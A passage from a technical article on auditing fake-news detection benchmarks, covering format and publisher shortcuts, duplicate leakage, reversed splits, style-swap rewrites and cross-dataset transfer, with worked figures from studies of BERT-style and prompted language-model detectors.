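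Sittar and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained detectors partly on their altered articles and tested them on ordinary true and fake news. A BERT detector's F1 rose slightly, from 0.778 to 0.789, when altered articles made up 10% of its training data, but fell to 0.432 at 30%, 50% and 90%. The identical scores suggest that the detector had started giving every item the same label, so part of the drop may be a training failure. The simpler detectors also got worse, by 7% on average.

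### Short versions and missing evidence

The quickest way to match length is to cut the articles down to the length of the posts, as Haroon did with a cap of 50 words. This can remove the part that makes an item false. Suppose the bridge is closed "until March" in the true Millbrook article and "until September" in the false one. If both are cut after 14 words, they read "MILLBROOK, Tuesday. The town council voted 6–3 to close the Mill Street footbridge until". The identical texts now have opposite labels, so any detector gets exactly one wrong.

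FakeNewsAMT avoided this problem by shortening the true stories before asking for fakes of the shortened versions. The four-version procedure avoids it by requiring the altered fact to appear in both the post and the article.

Either way of matching formats loses some evidence. Detectors may be less accurate on 35-word posts simply because these have less room for names, sources and other details to check. Benchmarks should therefore score articles and posts separately, with true and false items of the same length in each group.

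### What no amount of matching can add

If a builder matches the true and false items so well that nothing in the text distinguishes them without outside knowledge, a detector that sees only the text can't beat 50% accuracy. Matching removes misleading clues but adds no evidence of truth.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports an experiment close to this situation. Four language models judged claims about invented people, so they could not know any of the answers. Without a supporting news report, they accepted at most 1% of the false claims. With a single report from an invented outlet, they accepted between 6% and 93%, depending on the model. They accepted true claims at nearly the same rates.

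Knowledge of the world helps models judge claims about old facts but helps much less with news. The same study included false claims about facts the models had learned and legitimate updates to such facts. When given only the claim, one model, phi4, accepted 7% of the false claims and 5% of the updates, so it rejected nearly everything that contradicted what it had learned, whether or not the world had changed.

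A score on a matched benchmark should be reported with what the detector could consult, whether only the text, what it learned in training, or outside sources such as council minutes. If a detector with no outside information is 80% accurate on matched stories about last week's council votes, the result is suspicious, and the most likely explanation is that the builder missed a clue in the text that distinguishes the fakes.

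## Testing a dataset: what can be predicted without judging the claims

A dataset's builder can look for missed clues before comparing any detectors. The usual method is to withhold some or all of what a reader would need to judge the claims, then see how well a simple classifier still predicts the labels. Verma's September 2026 audit applied most of the common tests to ISOT, which has 21,417 true articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 false ones. Most of the tests used logistic regression on word frequencies, which gives each word or pair of words a weight and adds the weights. All the experiments with simple classifiers took about twelve minutes in total on one computer.

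### Baselines that never see the claims

A format-only baseline is a simple classifier that sees only format features, such as word count, exclamation marks and hashtags. Its accuracy gives a lower bound on TV, the distance between the formats of true and false items. If the baseline is 90% accurate on a balanced dataset, a detector can reach 90% from format alone, so a published score of 92% is not impressive.

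A high baseline means that a detector might be ignoring the claims, but doesn't prove that it is. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) examined this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On some datasets, a classifier given only the second sentence scores well. But when researchers edited the first sentence so that the right answer changed, models given both sentences mostly got the new answer right.

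A low baseline score is limited evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts, because it tests only the features the classifier was given. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) examined items that a classifier got wrong when it saw only the second sentence, and found that adding one word to the input solved 15% of them. Likewise, if a dataset builder's baseline counts words and exclamation marks and scores 50%, every false post could still end in a hashtag.

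A metadata-only baseline uses only the fields stored alongside the text, such as the date or section. On ISOT, the subject field alone gives an F1 of 1.000, because the true articles are labelled "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and the false ones carry six other labels. The dates also identify 2,926 false articles, which fall outside the period that the true ones cover.

This result rules out any detector that was given the subject field, but not detectors that read only the text. Those could also have used the tag "(Reuters)", which appears in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones. Searching for that tag would classify 99.6% of the collection correctly.

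Yet deleting the agency's name lowered the F1 of Verma's classifier by only half a point. The classifier may still have relied on the name, because other clues could take its place once it was gone. Deleting one clue at a time can therefore understate how much a classifier relies on each of them.

| What Verma's classifier used | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.000 |
| Headline and body, uncleaned | 0.994 |
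| Headline and body, without duplicates or the agency's name | 0.981 |
| Cleaned body only | 0.977 |
| Cleaned text, trained on 543 articles | 0.933 |
| Cleaned headline only | 0.927 |
| Cleaned text, without the 1,000 strongest words | 0.926 |

The audit doesn't include a format-only baseline, but it shows that some format features matter little on ISOT. Verma put the text in lower case, removed digits and nearly all punctuation, and scaled each article's word counts so that length had little effect. The classifier still reached 0.981, so it didn't need capitals, punctuation or length and must have relied mainly on wording.

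A layout clue can also be very reliable but rare. In the raw collection, 835 false articles and only one true article have a body shorter than 50 characters. A body this short almost always means the article is labeled false, but under 4% of the false articles have one.

### Headlines, small samples and deleted words

A headline-only baseline is a less clean test than a format-only one because a headline usually states a claim. "Council to demolish footbridge", for example, can be true or false without an article. But a headline lacks the supporting detail, so a high score, such as the 0.927 on ISOT, suggests that the labels can be predicted from wording or topic. A low score would not have shown that the dataset was free of such clues, since they could have been in the body.

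*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) recommends comparing a simple classifier with a much stronger one. On FakeNewsNet, a collection of stories checked by fact-checking sites, logistic regression on headlines was about 78% accurate, and a BERT model that also read the articles was 81% accurate. The words that most strongly suggested fake news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Fact-checkers of celebrity gossip pick out stories with sensational headlines about famous people, so a celebrity's name predicted the label "fake". On r/Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, the simple classifier was slightly more accurate than published BERT models (86.9% compared with 86.4%).

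A small gap can mean that the simple classifier picks up nearly all the available signal, or that neither model picks up much. The second may be true of FakeNewsNet. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) uses a version in which 75% of the articles are true. If Zhou and colleagues' version had similar proportions, always answering "true" would have scored only 3 points less than their headline classifier. A comparison like this needs to include the majority-class score.

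A learning curve shows how the score grows with the number of training items. Verma's classifier rose quickly:

| Training articles | F1 |
|---|---|
| 135 | 0.680 |
| 271 | 0.870 |
| 543 | 0.933 |
| 2,717 | 0.958 |
| 27,177 | 0.981 |

A classifier can't learn much about which events happened from a few hundred articles, so a learning curve that rises this quickly points to an easy pattern. That pattern could be format, publisher or topic, and the curve doesn't show which. A slow curve wouldn't show that the detector evaluates content either, because some shortcuts are hard to learn. In Marty and colleagues' experiments, models needed more images to learn the watermarks than to learn the digits.

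Deleting the most predictive words tests whether the score depends on only a few of them. Verma ranked single words by the size of their weights and removed the top ones from the vocabulary, along with any word pairs that contained them. F1 fell to 0.976 without the top 10 words, 0.960 without the top 100 and 0.926 without the top 1,000.

The slow fall on ISOT means the clues are spread over so many words that filtering them out won't work. If the fall had been steep, a builder could have deleted the giveaway words and kept the dataset. Among the strongest words, "said" and the names of weekdays point to true articles, as one would expect of newswire reports, while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" point to false ones and come from web publishing. But the strongest words also include "obama", "hillary" and "gop", which relate to a story's subject, so the test removes some content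 too.

### Duplicates and shuffled labels

When Verma split the uncleaned collection at random, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training set. A detector can classify these by remembering them. If it memorised every training article and guessed on everything else, its accuracy would be

0.194 + 0.806 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60.

Duplicates could raise a useless detector's score from 50% to about 60%, but they can't explain a score above 99%. Removing them lowered the F1 of Verma's classifier by 0.7 points, which means it could classify most of the duplicated articles without having seen them before. Some of the drop may also come from the change in class balance, because almost all the surplus copies were false articles. Removing them reduced the false share from 52% to 46%, which can lower F1 by itself.

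Verma looked only for exact copies, so the duplicate rate is a lower bound on the overlap between the training and test sets. If two sites ran the same story with different opening sentences, it would not count as a duplicate. A rate of zero would make the split cleaner, but the dataset could still contain shortcuts.

To check the experiment itself, Verma shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure. The ROC-AUC was 0.497, within sampling error of the 0.5 expected from guessing. A clearly higher figure would have revealed a mistake in the code, such as accidentally giving the classifier the label.

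A result at chance level doesn't show that the dataset is free of shortcuts. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with format along with every other link, so a benchmark of true articles and false posts would still pass this control. The control would also miss duplicates, because two copies of an article get unrelated labels and memorizing one label doesn't help predict the other.

### Testing on other topics

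All the tests so far use a random split or could use one. Verma also trained detectors on one set of subjects and tested them on another. The training articles came from "politicsNews" (true) and from "News", "politics" and "left-news" (false). The test articles came from "worldnews" (true) and from "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east" (false).

The F1 of Verma's best simple classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807, mostly because the share of fakes changed. The published figures are detailed enough to show how this happened. The error rates here are calculated from Verma's precision, recall and error counts.

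| | Random split | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes missed | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| True articles flagged | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Share of fakes in the test set | 46.1% | 11.9% |
| F1 | 0.991 | 0.807 |
| F1 with 46.1% fakes | 0.991 | 0.943 |

The second test set contains about 1,312 fakes and 9,712 true articles. The detector wrongly flags 5.5% of the true articles, or about 530, and correctly flags about 1,250 fakes, so its precision is only 70%. Verma then repeatedly drew smaller random samples of true articles to bring the share of fakes back to 46.1%. With about 1,530 true articles, the same error rate produces only 84 false alarms, and F1 rises to 0.943. Of the 18.4 F1 points lost, 13.6 came from the changed proportions and 4.8 from higher error rates on both fakes and true articles.

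Those extra mistakes could come from a badly placed threshold or from a worse ranking of the articles. To separate the two, Verma uses average precision, which is the average of the precision values at each fake when the articles are ranked from highest score to lowest. Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Verma describes this 5.2-point drop as a genuine loss that a change in proportions cannot affect.

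Average precision does depend on the share of fakes. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second, and when fakes are rare, each true article ranked too high lowers the score more. But the change in proportions can't explain the whole drop, since a test on later articles had a similar share of fakes (11.3%) and an average precision of 0.996.

ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportions of true and fake articles, fell from 0.9995 to 0.987. This means the chance of ranking a random true article and a random fake in the wrong order rose from 0.05% to 1.3%. Discrimination did get worse, but by less on this measure than it appears from the 5.2-point drop.

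Verma ran the same tests on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model:

| Detector and test set | F1 | Best F1 with any threshold | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, random split | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.9995 |
| DistilBERT, random split | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.0000 |
| Simple classifier, other topics | 0.807 | 0.889 | 0.987 |
| DistilBERT, other topics | 0.259 | 0.802 | 0.965 |

On other topics, DistilBERT flagged about 77% of the true articles. A better threshold would have recovered much of the lost performance, but DistilBERT also ranked articles less accurately than the simple classifier did. Its F1 averaged 0.258 over five training runs, so the poor result was not limited to one run. A developer would not have seen the problem in validation, because the validation articles came from the training topics and DistilBERT's F1 on them was 0.9995.

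Verma concludes that DistilBERT, the more powerful model, exploited the shortcut more fully. That is plausible, but DistilBERT's input also kept the digits and punctuation that Verma removed for the simple classifier. Verma argues that this richer input favours DistilBERT and so can't explain its worse result, but it could if the extra characters contained further shortcuts, such as more exclamation marks in false headlines, that held only for the training topics. Training DistilBERT on the stripped text would settle this.

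The topic split also leaves a major shortcut in place. Every true article in both halves comes from Reuters, so a detector that recognises Reuters can still do well. A split by date has the same problem, because newswire style doesn't change much in a year or two, and it hardly lowered the scores.

Verma last tested detectors trained on all of ISOT on the short claims in another dataset, LIAR. Their ROC-AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57, and none was as accurate as always answering "true" (56%). This shows that the detectors hadn't learned a general way of telling true from false. It doesn't show what they had learned, because, as Verma acknowledges, the publishers, length and genre all changed at once. ISOT articles average 415 tokens, while LIAR claims average 18. A test on articles from other publishers would come closer to isolating the cause.

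### Publishers that appear in both training and testing

Zhou and colleagues isolated the publisher's effect more cleanly. They used NELA-GT-2018, which labels articles by source, and compared a random split with one in which no site appeared in both the training and evaluation sets. In a third experiment, they used the random split again but shuffled the labels by site, so that all of a site's articles shared one arbitrary label.

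| Classifier | Random split | New sites | Labels shuffled by site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on headlines | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa on headlines | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa on headlines and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

Accuracy dropped by more than 10 points for every classifier once the sites no longer overlapped. RoBERTa predicted the shuffled labels with 95.0% accuracy (last column), almost as well as it had predicted the real ones. The shuffled labels had nothing to do with reliability, so the only way to predict them was to recognise the site. Verma's shuffling gave a chance-level result because it broke up each publisher's articles, which this version keeps together.

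The 95.0% shows that RoBERTa can recognise sites, but with the real labels it might also have used other signs of unreliability. Its accuracy on new sites is better evidence of what it did use. That accuracy averaged 80.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but ranged from below 60% to above 90% over five random divisions of the sites. RoBERTa did best on sites that resembled training sites with the same label, so even the 80.4% may partly reflect similarities between publishers.

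In *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, Bozarth and Budak (2020) found a similar drop in performance for detectors that other researchers had built. They first deleted about 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites. On NELA-GT, a detector based on common words and word pairs still had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 with a random split, but only 0.72 on sites it had never seen. Bozarth and Budak suggest that the remaining text identified some publishers. The *New York Times*, for example, usually refers to the president as "Mr."

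A detector that used only style and emotional language seemed more robust, with its ROC-AUC falling from 0.80 to 0.73 on new sites. This drop isn't directly comparable with the one in NELA-GT, because it comes from a collection about the 2016 US election in which the typical site contributed 13 articles, compared with about 1,100 in NELA-GT. With so few articles per site, there was less to memorise.

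The style detector's result of 0.73 also shows that some clues carry over from one publisher to another. Its features include word counts, readability and exclamation marks, all of which can be format shortcuts. If every true item is a news article and every false item is a generated post, holding out some newspapers leaves that difference in place, because the true items are still all articles. Splitting by publisher tests for publisher shortcuts, so a dataset builder needs a separate test for format shortcuts.

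The errors on new sites also varied by type of publisher. On the election data, all five detectors that Bozarth and Budak tested wrongly flagged articles from credible conservative sites more often than from credible liberal ones. Four of the five also wrongly flagged articles from small credible sites more often than from large ones. An average score doesn't show these differences, so the errors are worth breaking down by type of publisher.

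Kishi and colleagues provide the article-level transfer that Verma's LIAR test lacks. They trained BERT on ISOT and tested it on ISOT and two other collections:

| Test collection | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Kaggle's fake news collection | 54.8% | 0.354 |
| FakeNewsNet | 28.5% | 0.224 |

Their conclusion that ISOT is unsuitable for measuring how well a detector generalises seems right, but the scores need careful interpretation. If a detector gives every item the same label and is right on a share *p* of them, its macro F1 is *p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 0.548 this is 0.354, the published score for the Kaggle collection, so the detector evidently gave nearly every article there the same label. On FakeNewsNet, where about a quarter of the articles are fake, its accuracy of 28.5% suggests that it labelled nearly everything fake.

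DistilBERT did something similar on Verma's other topics, where its ranking was still good. Kishi and colleagues report no measure of ranking, so their detector might also have kept some ability to order the articles. Verma's LIAR test shows a failure of ranking but also changes the format, so neither study shows that ranking fails when the test set is still made up of articles.

### A surface check on financial news

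*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a surface-feature check of its benchmark, with reassuring results. GPT-4.1 altered each paragraph of financial news in one of four ways: reversing the direction of a change, altering numbers, exaggerating the tone or inventing a cause. After experts and annotators reviewed the rewrites, 1,826 pairs remained.

The builders also limited how much a rewrite could change the length. A rewrite that altered numbers had to be 0.85 to 1.25 times as long as the original, and one that exaggerated the tone had to be 0.90 to 1.30 times as long. They sent any rewrite outside its range back to the model. These limits allow more lengthening than shortening, so the false paragraphs could be slightly longer on average. If they were 10% longer, and the standard deviation of length were 40% of the average, the best length cut-off would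 classify about 55% of paragraphs correctly.

Jiang and colleagues trained a logistic regression to identify the type of alteration in each pair from four surface features: the ratio of the lengths, the differences in punctuation and in numbers, and the share of words in common. It did far worse than the median of 14 language models, which was about 88% accurate, so differences in length or punctuation can't account for most of the models' accuracy.

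Some of these features are legitimate evidence in this task. When the alteration is a changed number, a good answer should rely on the difference in numbers. The baseline did poorly even though it had both some real evidence and possible shortcuts to use, which makes the result more convincing.

The check covers only the task of naming the alteration, in which the model is given both versions. The benchmark also has a true-or-false task with a single paragraph, on which the models were between 45% and 54% accurate without examples. That is close to guessing, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts in the paragraphs, because the models were only prompted and did not learn from the labels.

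A trained detector might find a shortcut, since journalists wrote the true paragraphs and GPT-4.1 rewrote the false ones. The builders could test for this by training a simple classifier on single paragraphs, with both versions of each story on the same side of the train-test split. They could also have GPT-4.1 paraphrase the true paragraphs and see whether the classifier's score falls.

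## Testing a trained detector: reversed splits, rewrites and transfer

To test whether a particular detector uses the shortcuts that baselines reveal, researchers can train and test it on opposite pairings of format and label, rewrite the test items, or evaluate it on another dataset.

### Reversed splits

In a reversed split, the link between a feature and the label is the opposite of the link in training. For articles and posts, the procedure is:

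1. Collect or write all four kinds of item: true articles, true posts, false articles and false posts.
2. Divide the stories between training and testing, so that no story appears in both.
3. Train the detector on true articles and false posts only.
4. Test it on true posts and false articles.
5. Train a control detector on the same number of items, drawn equally from all four kinds, and give it the same test.
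6. Repeat the experiment with the pairings exchanged, so that training uses true posts and false articles.

Half the items in every set should be false, for a reason that comes up below.

Accuracy well below 50% shows that a detector has learned a rule that works in training and fails in the test. A detector that has learned nothing gets about half the items right, and one that judges claims gets more. A detector that is wrong nine times out of ten isn't guessing, since reversing its verdicts would make it 90% accurate. A fall from 80% to 55% is harder to interpret, because the test items might be more difficult.

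The size of the fall gives a rough estimate of how much the detector relies on the feature. If it follows the feature on a share *s* of the items and is right on a share *a* of the rest, its accuracy on the reversed test is

(1 − *s*) × *a*.

If the accuracy is 6.7% and *a* is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, then *s* is between 87% and 93%.

Luck can also push a score below 50% if the test set is small. Guessing usually gives a score between about 43% and 57% on a test with 200 items, but between about 28% and 72% on a test with 20.

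### Seven detectors on 16 datasets

Wan and colleagues ran reversed splits on seven detectors and 16 datasets, using at most 1,000 items from each dataset. Two of the detectors are prompted language models, Mistral and Llama 3. Two others train a small classifier on the output of BERT or DeBERTa, whose weights stay fixed. The remaining three (CMTR, DISC and CATCH) use techniques meant to reduce bias, such as summarising a text before classifying it.

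In their main experiments, Wan and colleagues used Llama 3 to rewrite every item in contrasting versions, such as formal and informal. They trained the detectors on formal true items and informal false ones, then tested them on informal true items and formal false ones. They repeated this with the pairings swapped and averaged the results. Each test set was a fifth of its dataset, or between 63 and 200 items.

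| Feature reversed | DeBERTa | BERT | CATCH | Llama 3 (prompted) | Mistral (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary split) | 80.2% | 78.1% | 78.2% | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Rewriting prompt | 11.2% | 17.3% | 16.9% | 54.8% | 52.6% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 9.1% | 17.0% | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| Tone | 6.7% | 8.8% | 14.9% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| Word choice | 6.4% | 7.0% | 16.1% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| Writer's age | 74.6% | 73.4% | 73.1% | 53.8% | 54.5% |
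| Writer's gender | 74.0% | 74.3% | 74.6% | 53.6% | 53.0% |

The accuracy of all five trained detectors collapsed when sentiment, tone or word choice was the reversed feature. The techniques for reducing bias helped little. With tone reversed, CATCH was right 14.9% of the time, and CMTR and DISC about 10%.

Llama 3 rewrote the items with one of three general prompts: paraphrase the text, rewrite it to be more convincing, or turn it into a piece of news. In training, the true items came from one prompt and the false items from another, and the test swapped the two prompts. The 11.2% in the row for the rewriting prompt is an average over all six pairings, so it doesn't show that paraphrasing alone ruins a detector.

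For short posts, the third prompt changes the genre. Llama 3 turned a one-sentence post about a siege in a Sydney café into a news bulletin with a headline and a dateline, while its paraphrase of the same post was still one sentence. Of all these experiments, this one is the most like a benchmark of articles and posts. It is also the least controlled, because the bulletin included invented details, such as the time the siege began.

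The rows for age and gender work as a control. Llama 3 was supposed to imitate young, elderly, male and female writers, but its imitations were so poor that three human raters couldn't match the texts to the writers. Reversing these labels lowered DeBERTa's score by only about 6 points. These texts went through the same model and the same reversal, so neither can explain the much larger falls in the other rows.

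Errors in the rewrites can't explain these results either. Three people judged whether the two texts in a pair described the same fact. Half the pairs were an original and its rewrite, and the other half were unrelated texts. The judges were right 91% of the time on average. Some rewrites may well have changed a claim, but too few to push accuracy down to 6.7%.

On AntiVax, the collection of vaccine tweets, DeBERTa's accuracy on the reversed test fell as training went on. Across the datasets, the trained detectors became more confident as their predictions got worse. A developer watching only the training error would have seen no problem.

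These figures describe a worst case. The feature predicted the label perfectly in training and was wrong every time in the test, which Wan and colleagues call an extreme setup. On a real platform, the link between format and label would usually weaken without reversing completely. The invented detector from earlier scored 51% rather than 6% when the two were unrelated. The table therefore doesn't show that DeBERTa would be wrong about 93% of informal news.

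The prompted models, which never see the training labels, had scores that barely changed, but those scores were not far above guessing to begin with. Averaging over both pairings would hide any bias these models already had. For example, a model that trusts formal writing might be right 70% of the time when the formal items are true, but only 40% when they are false. Its average would be 55%, the same as for a model that ignores tone and is right 55% of the time in both cases.

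### Reversed splits without rewriting

Wan and colleagues also made reversed splits from unaltered items. They sorted the items by sentiment, style and topic, using automatic classifiers, and by how predictable the wording was. This avoids any damage from rewriting but leaves very few suitable items, with test sets of only 2 to 92 items. The published scores are the best of five runs.

Some of the results are therefore close to meaningless. On a collection of tweets about Covid conspiracy theories, DeBERTa's accuracy doubled from 50% to 100% when style was reversed, but the test set had two tweets, so the model classified only one more tweet correctly. The AntiVax result mentioned earlier, in which reversing style made no difference, came from 14 tweets.

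The share of false items also changed between training and testing, which can produce very low scores even if the detector uses no shortcut. In Streaming-Misinfo, a set of short factual statements, nearly 90% of the items in both classes have a neutral style. The training set combined neutral false items with subjective true ones, so about 87% of it was false. The test set combined neutral true items with subjective false ones, so only about 12% of it was false. A detector that labeled every item false would have scored about 12%. DeBERTa scored 14.1%, down from 97.8% for the control, but this drop doesn't show that it used style.

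The result on Pheme, where reversing sentiment cut DeBERTa's accuracy by about two thirds, has the same weakness. The training set was about 79% true and the test set about 32% true. DeBERTa got 9 of 29 items right, or 31%, which is what always answering "true" would give. BERT got only 2 of the 29 right, so it probably did use sentiment. (Wan and colleagues publish counts for whole datasets and not for each split, so these shares are estimates.)

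The rewritten versions avoid this problem because every item exists in both styles, so the share of false items stays the same when the pairing changes. There is strong evidence that detectors readily learn shortcuts, but almost all of it comes from shortcuts the researchers added.

### Style swaps

A reversed split shows what a training method will learn if a shortcut is available. A style swap tests a detector that someone has already trained, perhaps on a benchmark with no reversed version:

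1. Rewrite each test item in two contrasting styles, with the same instructions for true and false items and without giving the writer the labels.
2. Make a plain paraphrase of each item as a control.
3. Have readers check that every version makes the same claims.
4. Count how often the verdict differs between the two styles, and how often it differs between the original and the plain paraphrase.

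If a detector passes the Millbrook hotel story as an article but flags it as a post, and both versions make the same claims, the format has changed the verdict. This test works even if nobody knows whether the story is true. It also needs a paraphrase in the original format for comparison, because some verdicts are so close to the threshold that almost any change of wording would flip them.

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) ran an early version of this test. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite true test articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and false ones in the style of CNN. They then tested 13 detectors on the rewrites, ten trained and three prompted. The trained detectors lost 9 to 15 points of F1 on political stories from PolitiFact, 3 to 6 on celebrity stories from GossipCop, and 13 to 32 on LUN, a collection of reliable news alongside satire, hoaxes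 and propaganda.

A prompted Llama 2 model had the largest drop in the study, 38 points, so a shortcut in the benchmark's labels can't have caused that drop.

Wu and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on LUN depend more on style than those trained on the other datasets because satire, hoaxes and propaganda are each written in a distinctive way. That seems right, but the experiment had no plain paraphrase for comparison. The prompt specified a publisher's style without forbidding changes to the facts, so some of the loss may come from the rewriting itself rather than the change of style.

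### Three kinds of rewriting in MANTIS

The test in *MANTIS*, from October 2026, is more careful. GPT-5-mini rewrote English articles in six ways, which form three pairs:

- writing style, either mainstream newspaper or tabloid;
- emotional expression, either neutral or intensified;
- framing, either as useful public information or as something to react to and share.

The model was told to change only one of these at a time, to keep every name, number, date and source, and not to add a dateline or byline. In the check of 60 rewrites described earlier, 58 kept the claims and 57 made the intended change.

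As in Wu and colleagues' test, the false articles got the more respectable version and the true ones the more sensational version. The MANTIS researchers counted how often at least one of the three rewrites overturned a verdict that had been correct on the original. These are the results for some ordinary trained detectors:

| Detector and dataset | F1, original | F1, style | F1, emotion | F1, framing | Correct verdicts overturned |
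|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, PolitiFact | 89.8 | 81.5 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 17.1% |
| DeBERTa, PolitiFact | 88.9 | 85.2 | 90.1 | 80.6 | 18.6% |
| RoBERTa, GossipCop | 74.3 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 75.1 | 15.7% |
| BERT, GossipCop | 74.8 | 72.9 | 72.6 | 74.4 | 17.8% |

On GossipCop, the rewrites overturned about one in six correct verdicts but hardly changed F1, so they must also have corrected many wrong ones. This looks more like general instability than reliance on style, because these rewrites should have pushed a detector that treats respectable prose as a sign of true news towards the wrong answer.

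The overturned share is also bound to look high because each article has three chances to fail. If each rewrite flipped only 5.5% of the correct verdicts, independently of the others, the total would be

1 − 0.945³ ≈ 15.6%.

A plain paraphrase would have shown how much of this was noise. The drops of 8 or 9 points on PolitiFact are better evidence of a real effect, although its test set has only 90 articles.

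The most damaging kind of rewriting varied by detector and by article. On GossipCop, a prompted Llama 3.1 model got 41 articles wrong only after a change of style, 42 only after a change of emotion and 82 only after a change of framing. A test with one kind of rewriting would have missed at least 83 of these 165 articles.

Prompted models did much worse in the MANTIS test than in Wan and colleagues' experiments. For example, the F1 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on PolitiFact fell from 80.4 to 60.9 after the change of style. The two findings are compatible because the MANTIS test uses only the pairing that would mislead a reader who trusts respectable prose, while Wan and colleagues averaged over both pairings.

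The MANTIS rewrites and those of Wu and colleagues are all still news articles, so a detector could pass both tests and still label every short post false. A test for the shortcut in a benchmark of articles and posts has to use rewrites that change length and genre.

### What a failed transfer can mean

Unlike reversed splits and rewrites, a transfer test needs only another labelled dataset. Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, compared 12 methods on ten English datasets. In one experiment they trained on one dataset and tested on the others, and in another they trained on nine and tested on the tenth. The trained detectors did well on their own datasets but poorly on others. Dell’Oglio and colleagues warn against naming a cause for this, because topic, genre, source, date and the meaning of the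 labels all change together between datasets.

Results from Kishi and colleagues show several of these causes mixed together. The articles in FakeNewsNet are mostly about entertainment, while those in ISOT and the Kaggle collection are mostly about politics. A detector trained on FakeNewsNet had a macro F1 of 0.768 on FakeNewsNet but 0.462 on the Kaggle articles. It might have learned which celebrities attract false rumours, which would not help it classify political stories.

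The meaning of "fake" can also change between datasets. NELA-GT labels whole publishers, while FakeNewsNet uses checks of individual stories, so a detector that learns to recognise unreliable publishers may do well on NELA-GT and still fail on FakeNewsNet. *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (2025) examined a similar difference by training detectors on publisher labels and testing them on Facebook links that people had labelled by hand. Features of writing style, combined with features related to social media and advertising income, transferred better than the words themselves. Transfer results alone therefore can't prove whether a detector depends on style.

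Class proportions also affect scores, as they did in Verma's test on other topics. Kishi and colleagues trained a detector on NELA-GT articles from 2019. Its macro F1 was 0.787 on articles from 2019 and 0.613 on articles from 2020. The labelling rules were the same, but the share of fakes had risen from 22% to 52%. Suppose a detector catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of true articles in both years. Its macro F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.76 because of the new proportions alone. That is about 4 points of the 17-point drop, so something else must have changed.

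New publishers are one likely explanation, since the collection grew from 261 to 519 sources. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) found in *Yesterday's News* that unfamiliar types of publisher were especially hard for a detector, while articles from the same publishers in other years were easier than expected.

Format can also make a detector fail on a second dataset, and may be why Haroon's Urdu detector called nearly everything in a second collection fake. To isolate the effect of format, a researcher needs a second dataset with the same topics, publishers, labelling rules and share of fakes, but different formats. A reversed split is a transfer test of this kind.

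A high score on a new dataset can also be misleading. Kishi and colleagues' detector, trained on the Kaggle collection, scored 0.631 on that collection's test set and 0.816 on ISOT. The detector can hardly have learned more about ISOT than about the collection it was trained on, so the higher score reflects how very easy ISOT's true and false articles are to tell apart.

In *Too Good to Be True?* (2025), Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo argued that published scores exaggerate how well detectors generalise, but their experiment used only one dataset and no trained detector, so it did not test transfer. They gave four language models 184 news documents. The true ones came from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and the false ones from fact-checking sites. They prompted the models to ignore any facts they knew and judge only qualities of the text, such as coherence, sources, sensational language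 and structure.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was 92.9% accurate. The other three caught nearly all the fakes but rejected many true stories. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 57.6% of the true stories, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted fewer than 40%. When Gambarra and colleagues added definitions and examples of different kinds of falsehood, Llama's accuracy fell to 79%.

Gambarra and colleagues take the weak results as support for their argument. Their conclusion may be right, but the 92.9% figure is evidence against it. It suggests that checking for signs of professional journalism was almost enough on this collection, unless Llama also used facts it had been told to ignore. Reuters and the BBC closely match the checklist in the prompt.

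### Training detectors to ignore style

Several research groups have tried to train detectors that rely less on style. Most of the methods use a language model to rewrite the training data.

Wan and colleagues' method, SMF, rewrites every item before training and again before classification. One version paraphrases the text, another summarises its facts, and another makes its emotional tone neutral. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on the reversed splits with each version:

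| Feature reversed | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompt | 11.2% | 30.2% | 36.2% | 21.3% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Word choice | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838%, but these relative figures make the results look better than they are. The 838% is for DISC, whose accuracy rose from 6.8% to 63.9% with word choice reversed. DeBERTa improved by 679% with tone reversed, but only to about the level of guessing. Most of the other results are below 50%, so the detector was still relying on what remained of the shortcut. Combining two versions worked better on AntiVax, where accuracy with tone reversed reached 79%. With the rewriting prompt reversed, the best combination reached only 34%.

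SMF also slightly lowers accuracy when there is no strong shortcut to remove. In the experiments with the writer's age and gender, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

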